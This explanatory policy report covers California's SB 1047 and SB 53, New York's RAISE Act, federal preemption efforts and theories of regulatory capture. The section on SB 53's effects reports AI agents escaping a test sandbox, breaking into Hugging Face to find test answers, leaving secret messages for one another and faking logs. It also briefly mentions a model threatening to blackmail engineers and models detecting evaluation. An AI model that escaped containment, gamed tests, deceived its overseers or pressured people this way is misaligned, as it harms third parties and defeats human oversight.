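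Most large developers opposed the bill. Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July, offering to support the bill if he changed it. The company argued that safety research was too young for a regulator to write detailed rules, and that the state should instead penalise developers whose carelessness led to disaster. Amendments in August removed the planned regulator and the attorney general's power to seek penalties for poor safety practices before they caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. OpenAI remained opposed. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow progress and that the federal government should take the lead. Eight California members of Congress also wrote to Newsom and called the bill's concerns "hypothetical", as Mission Local reports.

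The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that passed in late August would still have barred developers from training a large model until they were able to shut it down. They would also have needed a written safety protocol with a testing procedure, detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether they were following it. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

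The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*, he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and wrote that regulation should follow empirical evidence about what AI systems can do.

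Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. California legislators have not overridden a veto for more than four decades.

### The rival polls

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both said that Californians agreed with them. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians three times in the summer of 2024 and found 59%, 65% and 70% in favour of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, reported that 28% supported it and 46% opposed it.

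The two organisations asked very different questions. The institute told respondents that the bill would require companies to safety-test advanced AI and make them liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken appropriate precautions, but it mentioned no costs. The Chamber told respondents that a new state agency would determine how companies could develop AI models, and that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for failing to carry out the orders of state bureaucrats. It added that some people expected the bill to drive companies and jobs out of California.

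The Chamber's wording was less accurate. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing large model, and few small startups spend that much. The August amendments also removed the agency from the bill. The institute's description was closer to the text, but it gave only the case for the bill. Few respondents in either poll are likely to have known much about SB 1047 beforehand, so both polls mainly measured reactions to the description in the question. A fairer question would have stated the cost threshold and given an argument from each side.

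A legislator who wanted to follow public opinion could therefore cite a majority for the bill or a plurality against it. Voters had given no clear direction, so groups with a stake in the outcome paid for polls.

### SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom named the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes to help lead the state's work on AI guardrails (*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Their working group published a draft report in March 2025. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the group asked legislators to consider requiring companies to disclose risks, having an independent third party evaluate models, protecting whistleblowers, and setting up a system for reporting harmful models to the government.

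The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June. According to a CalMatters story in Pasadena Now, the evidence of risk had grown in the three months since the draft. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had threatened to blackmail engineers, and another assessment had found that frontier models can detect when someone is evaluating them.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, began as a measure on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he turned it into a transparency bill for the largest developers, and he credited the working group's "trust, but verify" approach in his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The July version would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the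 Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The bill also required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a crisis, but did not require them to keep that ability.

By September, the bill no longer required audits. The committee's analysis that month attributes the late changes to opponents' concerns. Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill, told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). Business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

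Late amendments also narrowed the whistleblower protections, as Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The signed law protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who notices a danger does not get the new protection.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). The law requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services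 a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Technology companies then lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed changes to scale it back (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). Hochul signed the original act in December on condition that legislators pass a second bill to amend it, as New York governors often do in such disputes. In her memorandum, she objected that the original act would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*).

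The Senate passed the amendments by 58 votes to 1 in January 2026 and the Assembly followed in March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. Hochul signed them on 27 March, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of its text now repeats California's law. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

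Hochul's reason partly supports the change. A company cannot be sure what a court will consider an "unreasonable risk", while a duty to publish a document is easy to understand. But legislators could also have fixed the vagueness by writing more precise safety requirements. The California text they borrowed sets no particular standards for what developers must disclose, as the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted, so a company can write a weak framework and fully comply with it.

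New York's legislators kept some of what they had passed, including a deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and lets that office make rules. California's emergency office has no comparable power over how developers manage risk.

### The four texts compared

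The table covers the two California texts and the two versions of the RAISE Act. Its entry for the audit requirement in New York's original act comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That entry is uncertain because the summary seems to combine the June bill with later changes. It lists the new financial-services office, which came from Hochul's agreement with legislators.

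| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations and $100 million in computing cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same two thresholds as SB 1047 | As SB 53, with academic exemptions |
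| Safety tests | Developer writes and follows a testing procedure; no release if risk is unreasonable | Developer follows its own published framework and summarises the results | Written safety protocol; no release if risk is unreasonable | As SB 53 |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Every year, by Davis Wright Tremaine's account | None |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
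| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services, and attorney general |

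The penalties shrank the most. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing to train a model could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That equals 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties, which would have $500 million in revenue.

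California was still building its capacity to enforce the law when it took effect. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in February 2026 that he was setting up an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*). The Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports through its cybersecurity centre (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). At least one specialist, Michael Chen, has joined that office. While at Oxford, he worked on *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer.

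### Why the laws got weaker

Regulatory capture is the most common accusation. Companies lobbied against all three bills, and each bill lost provisions afterwards. The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 closely match Anthropic's requests, but this is weak evidence of capture, because the company gave a public reason that an impartial legislator could accept and the amended bill still covered Anthropic. People also disagree about whether the public would have been better off with a new regulator in 2024.

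Capture is a more plausible explanation for the removal of audits. Newsom had justified his veto partly by the need for evidence, and the working group he appointed recommended independent evaluation. The July version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement after businesses objected, although the evidence of risk had been growing. Better evidence can explain why SB 53 relies on transparency, which the working group favoured, but not why it lost the audits. The shortage of auditors doesn't explain this either, because the 2030 start date had already addressed it.

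Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, that it did not cover small models, is also hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53. That law covers models above the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test that exempts more companies. According to its findings, smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future, and legislators may need to act again. A defender of the veto could argue that a narrow law does less damage when its duties are light, but Newsom's veto message warned about a false sense of security, which a light law can create just as easily.

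Wiener describes the outcome as a compromise. He told KQED, in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill "that is meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". The Assembly vote on SB 1047 makes this plausible, because a senator who cannot override a veto must accept the governor's terms or get nothing. New York's amended act also looks like a compromise, since each side gave something up. But this explains only why legislators gave way, not why the governors wanted less.

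The governors may have had aims of their own. *Newsom Is Trying to Have It Both Ways on AI* (Smith, 2026) describes Newsom as preparing for a probable presidential bid while AI becomes a harder subject politically. A candidate in that position would oppose strict rules while his party's donors and members of Congress disliked them, and favour them once voters became alarmed. Newsom's record fits this pattern. He vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, then proposed most of its main duties himself in November 2026, when he had less than two months left in office and would not have to sign or enforce the result. But several serious AI incidents happened between those dates, so he may instead have changed his mind because of the evidence.

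Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since changed jobs. Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's working group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the Carnegie project, is at OpenAI. Two others went to Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work. Later employment is sometimes a sign of capture, but these moves don't show that anyone shaped their advice to please a future employer. The field is small, and the group Cuéllar helped lead recommended the independent evaluation that legislators later dropped from SB 53.

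The best evidence for or against capture would come from dated drafts. Capture becomes more likely if a clause in a final law copies wording that a company sent to the governor's office and the governor's staff had no earlier draft of it. It becomes less likely if a staff memorandum recommended the same change before any lobbyist asked for it. Records of a governor's other decisions would help identify political motives. A governor who cares mainly about public attention can be expected to weaken obscure bills and strengthen prominent ones, whichever industry is involved. Culpepper's work on quiet politics predicts the same pattern.

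### What SB 53 has produced

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Carnegie report, its purpose is to produce evidence about AI risks that later policy can use. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policies and late ones may leave people exposed. The law should therefore be judged largely by the information it has brought out.

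The California legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic released its compliance framework in December 2025, before the law required one. The law adds a duty to follow the frameworks and a ban on materially misleading statements about doing so. A developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they came close to certain red lines.

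Within six weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first accusation of a breach. It said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). Such disputes depend on how to interpret a document that the accused company wrote, and SB 53 excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

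The more serious case came in the summer, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off, inside an environment with no direct route to the internet. According to the company's account in KQED, the models reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the one service that fetched outside software, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, to look for the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The research nonprofit METR later found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

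OpenAI did not have to report the incident to California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" does not count.

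KQED reads that exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. The wording could also be read as not covering the faked logs, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI itself. Even then, the state would have had to find a materially higher risk of an event that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused over $1 billion of damage.

SB 1047 defined a reportable incident more broadly. A developer would have had to report a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener believes the Hugging Face attack would have qualified. The attack was one of the listed types of event, but OpenAI could have disputed whether it increased the risk of critical harm.

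Nearly everything the public knows about the attack came from the two companies and from investigators OpenAI chose to admit. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine only 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that mandatory audits could have helped prevent such failures. An audit under SB 1047 would have examined whether OpenAI was following its own protocol, so the audit's value would have depended on what the protocol covered.

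No official count of incident reports exists yet. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records law and requires the Office of Emergency Services to send an aggregated summary to the legislature and the governor each year, starting in January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also called it "no secret" that no company's models had reached the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. The summer's attack did not reach them either. Bonta has opened an investigation into the attack, but no fine under SB 53 has become public.

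### The return of the dropped provisions

California legislators passed two laws on auditors in 2026. SB 813 sets up state-approved organisations that can verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 gives companies a modest incentive to do so, because a court may consider an audit as evidence if someone later sues over harm from an AI system.

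In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and propose further measures. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. The proposals, released on 18 November, would make the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and allow officials to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input, a power that was not in SB 1047.

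OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). California bills normally take effect the following January, so one that Becerra signed in 2027 would apply from 2028. An urgency clause would bring it into force sooner, but that requires a two-thirds vote in each house, which SB 1047 did not get in the Assembly. Federal officials are also challenging state AI laws, and New York and Illinois, which have passed laws similar to SB 53, face the same pressure.

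## The attempt to override state AI laws

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over any conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. The effect on state law depends on whether Congress sets a ceiling or a floor. If a federal law gave AI developers 15 days to report a safety incident, a ceiling would override New York's 72-hour deadline, while a floor would leave it in place and override only state deadlines longer than 15 days.

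Since May 2025, opponents of state AI laws have tried to override them through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order, an agency statement, lawsuits and several draft statutes. None had produced a federal statute by December 2026. The dispute is about which legislature acts for the public: Congress, which all Americans elect, or the state legislatures, which have passed most of the laws.

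### One rulebook or fifty

President Donald Trump called for a single national set of AI rules in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He said that 50 sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and slow American companies in a race with foreign adversaries. He also argued that some states regulate beyond their borders.

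The complaint about borders is serious because voters delegate oversight to the legislators they elect. Californians elect the legislature that passed SB 53, but the law also affects models used by people in Ohio, who cannot vote for that legislature. Only Congress answers to voters in both states. But Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier developers, so cancelling the state laws now would leave those companies with no comparable duties.

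The argument that differing state laws make compliance hard is weaker for frontier safety than for other uses of AI. New York's law largely matches California's, and both exempt start-ups from their main duties. A firm that sells hiring software across the country has a stronger case that it faces a patchwork of state laws. In July 2025, Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws and nearly 1,000 more proposals, though legislatures pass only a fraction of what their members propose.

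Some state officials also want federal regulation of AI. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Much of the disagreement is about whether states should stop regulating AI before Congress has written its own rules.

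### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget bill, which Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, but this kind of budget bill needs only a simple majority, so Republicans could pass it without Democrats. The House passed the bill in May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

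Senate rules keep provisions with no real effect on the budget out of such bills. On 5 June, the Senate Commerce Committee released a version that tied the ten-year moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding. The moratorium was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

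Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the Senate text would undermine state laws on consumer privacy and children's safety online. Over the last weekend of June, she and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, agreed on a compromise that, according to Inside Privacy, would have shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. The agreement collapsed almost at once. By the end of 30 June, Blackburn was a lead sponsor of an amendment to remove the moratorium, alongside the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against.

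That margin exaggerates the opposition. Republicans held 53 seats, so the 47 senators on the Democratic side needed four Republican votes to remove the moratorium. The Markup (2025) reports that a handful of Republicans had already opposed the moratorium over deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Once the amendment was sure to pass, voting to keep the moratorium could not save it and would only have given the remaining Republicans' opponents something to use against them. Even Cruz voted to remove it. The result shows that the moratorium could not get 50 votes, but not how many senators disliked it.

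### How the opposition organised

The moratorium drew opposition because it was so broad. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) lists 40 attorneys general, hundreds of state legislators and hundreds of public interest organisations against it. Seventeen Republican governors also wrote to the leaders of Congress in opposition. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, was among those who supported the moratorium, although his own attorney general opposed it.

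Each of these groups had something to lose. Attorneys general would have lost laws to enforce, and legislators would have lost the power to write them. Child-safety campaigners had won protections at the state level. Musicians had a 2024 Tennessee law against the unauthorised imitation of their voices, which gave Blackburn a well-organised constituency at home. Few of these people had organised to regulate AI. Olson's account of lobbying as a by-product fits them well, because they already had offices, mailing lists and access to senators, and could use them for a new purpose at little extra expense.

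The diffuse public thus gained representatives who did not need its contributions, but only while the proposal threatened so many interests at once. A narrower measure aimed at catastrophic-risk laws would give musicians and most child-safety groups little reason to fight it, and later proposals have moved in that direction.

### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress passes this bill nearly every year, and members who vote against it risk seeming to oppose the armed forces. The leaders gave up in early December after members of both parties objected.

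Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. An executive order directs federal officials and cannot itself cancel a state law, so it relied on other means:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money.
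- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had 90 days to explain when its own statute overrides state AI laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models within 90 days of the Commerce list.
- White House advisers had to draft a recommendation to Congress for a preemptive statute.

The order barred the recommendation from proposing to override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. These exemptions cover some of the issues on which opponents are best organised, but they bind only the advisers who wrote the recommendation, not the task force. The order also directed Commerce to look for laws that make developers disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Disclosure is the main duty in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

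Officials have carried out the order slowly. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March 2026. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, which the law firm Jenner & Block wrote after a federal court filing on 24 April, reports that the department had still not released it. This also delayed the communications commission, whose deadline is counted from the list's publication. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in June the Associated Press found no indication that the White House had withheld money from any state.

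State legislators introduced more AI bills, including some by Republicans, in 2026 than in 2025, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum. Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a frontier-safety bill that includes a requirement to hire an independent auditor, which New York and California had dropped. The threat of a federal challenge may still have made some bills weaker, which a count would not show. The Associated Press found legislators retreating from their broadest earlier proposals.

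On 1 July, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a draft policy statement. The reasoning, already set out in the order, is that if a state law makes a company alter a model's truthful output, the altered output deceives customers, and the federal ban on deception should override the state law. The draft used Colorado's AI Act as its example, although Colorado had replaced that act seven weeks earlier. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement would in any case carry limited weight in court, because judges no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they enforce.

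### The lawsuits

Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the Colorado act on 9 April 2026. The act required developers and users of AI to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and college admissions. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the suit on 24 April. It argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the administration's first move in court against a state's power to regulate AI. Jenner & Block pointed out that the department's announcement did not mention the new task force and that its complaint did not discuss effects on other states.

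StateScoop reports that xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general then jointly asked the court to pause the case because legislators might replace the act. Legislators did replace it, and on 14 May Polis signed a new law based on notices to consumers. EPIC says the new law drops many of the disputed provisions, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. A win for xAI on equal-protection grounds would have had little effect on the frontier-safety laws, since SB 53 has no discrimination rule. The company's separate free-speech claim might have been more useful against laws that compel disclosure.

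In August, the department filed a statement supporting xAI in a second case, against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude pictures of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The ban resembles the consumer and child protections that the White House had said it would not target. Another Justice Department task force, separate from the one that challenges states, coordinates enforcement against the misuse of AI, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

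### The bills of 2026

On 20 March, the White House recommended that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The draft revived the fight between the states and the administration, according to Mackie's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Industry, labour and civil-society groups all found reasons to oppose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat undercut the draft.

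Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill would exempt general laws, rules for users of AI, protections for minors and state purchasing, so the groups that defeated the moratorium would mostly keep what they had fought for.

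How much the states lose could depend on the meaning of "new". If it means obligations that a state adds after the federal act passes, SB 53 would survive, but the independent testing that Newsom proposed in November might not. If it means anything beyond the federal requirements, SB 53 could be at risk too.

Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After the midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, Trahan published a summary on 19 November that calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective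 than the federal one would stand.

Under a federal floor, somebody has to judge whether the state or federal law protects people more. Suppose the federal act gave companies 15 days to report a long list of incidents, and a state gave them three days to report a short list. The state's rule would be faster but cover fewer incidents, and a company could ask a court to strike it down.

| Route | Position in early December 2026 |
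|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill | The Senate removed it 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 |
| Preemption in the defence bill | House leaders dropped it in December 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365 | In force, but it has overridden no state law |
| FTC policy statement | Still a proposal |
| Colorado lawsuit | The state replaced the law before any ruling |
| Minnesota lawsuit | The Justice Department has backed xAI |
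| FRONTIER Act | Not passed; its Democratic lead sponsor now wants a floor |

The table draws partly on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (29 November 2026). The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress on 3 January unless both chambers pass it before then. If it expires, its sponsors would have to introduce it again, and any later version would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

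### Did the quieter routes work better?

Culpepper's theory implies that the industry should do better where few voters are watching. Some of the record fits this prediction. The House passed the moratorium, though at least one member who voted for the bill did not know the moratorium was in it. The moratorium then failed in the Senate after opponents had spent weeks publicising it. The only state law that lost much of its force did so during a lawsuit, and few voters follow lawsuits.

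Colorado is poor evidence that litigation worked. Legislators were already considering a replacement when the parties asked for the pause, and the governor who signed the replacement had supported the moratorium a year earlier. The other quiet routes have produced delays and proposals. They are quiet only by comparison, since Trump signed his order on camera with Cruz beside him.

The 99 to 1 vote is also an odd example of high salience. Senators voted before dawn on an amendment to a tax and spending bill, and AI was still a low priority for voters a year later. Most voters probably never heard of the moratorium. Governors, attorneys general and campaign groups knew about it and could reach senators directly. Wilson's and Olson's accounts of organised interests explain the result at least as well as public attention does.

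There were only seven attempts in 18 months, so a single different decision would change the pattern. The people deciding also differed. A president can sign an order without a majority, while a moratorium in a budget bill would fail if more than a few Republican senators opposed it. The proposals ranged from a ten-year ban with no federal rules to a federal minimum that protects stricter state laws. Officials turned to executive action after losing in Congress, when their opponents were already organised. A better test would follow similar proposals through different routes and count the news coverage before each decision.

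The next Congress may come closer to providing one. AI was rarely the headline issue in the midterm campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). If that remains true while committees define "developer" and "more protective", Culpepper's theory predicts that companies will have more success influencing those definitions than they had with the moratorium.

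## How industry influence on AI rules has been measured

Critics have alleged regulatory capture in the California and New York laws, which means claiming both that companies tried to influence the rules and that the rules would have been different if the companies had not tried. Public records often confirm the first claim, but the second is much harder to establish. Most measurements of industry influence on AI policy address only the first.

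### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation, and that governments design and operate it mainly for the industries' benefit. A common view at the time was that governments regulate to protect the public when markets fail. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although scholars now closely associate the article with that idea.

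Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products and help with fixing prices. He thought limits on competitors were often worth more than money. American oil import quotas raised the cost of petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year. By his account, the industry would have been equally content with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new company that entered the business. Stigler's explanation was that industries succeed because a few well-informed producers organise and consumers do not, an idea ProMarket (2021) traces to Olson.

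To test the theory, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. He expected higher limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where railways carried freight over long distances (over which trucks competed poorly) and where good roads could bear heavy loads. All three expectations held for four-wheel trucks in the 48 states. An extra 100 miles in the average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher, and the three factors together explained half of the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks they explained only a quarter, and the estimate for road quality was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

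These results are consistent with railways and farmers getting the rules they wanted, but the calculation includes no data on what the railways did. Road quality also reflects the general public's interest in undamaged highways. Stigler had better evidence of railway involvement in Texas and Louisiana. Both states limited trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, to 7,000 pounds of cargo, half the limit for trucks that served only one.

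He also held that scholars should deduce a law's purpose from its effects, by asking who gains and who loses. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, repeat the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation shifts income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

### The price of an official's silence

Stigler mostly treated the state as a single supplier of favours. Laffont and Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), separated Congress from the agency that works for it. In their model, the agency sometimes learns how efficient a regulated firm is, and can report or hide what it finds. An efficient firm would lose profit if Congress knew its true costs, so it has a reason to reward the agency for silence. A government tester who finds a dangerous capability in a new AI model is in the same position between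 the legislature and the developer.

Suppose the developer would lose R if the official reported the finding. It would then spend anything up to R to prevent the report. Only part of that spending benefits the official, because the developer cannot openly hand over cash. It has to use indirect favours, such as a later job or a consulting contract, which cost the company more than they are worth to the recipient. Let k be the value that reaches the official for each dollar the developer spends. The best possible offer is then worth kR to the official. If s is everything that honest reporting is worth to the official, including promotion, professional pride and staying out of trouble, the official has no reason to hide the finding when:

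s ≥ kR

If R is $100 million and k is 0.1, honest reporting must be worth at least $10 million to the official. Governments do not pay bonuses that large, so they have to change the other terms.

Restricting officials' later employment lowers k by closing off one of the easiest ways to reward them. If restrictions cut k to 0.01, honest reporting needs to be worth only $1 million. A legislature can also lower R. Laffont and Tirole's first result is that governments respond to the threat of capture by reducing interest groups' stakes in regulation. With k at 0.1, if a finding led to a delay that cost the developer $20 million, instead of a cancelled release that cost $100 million, the threshold would fall from $10 million to $2 million. But the public would get less protection from each finding.

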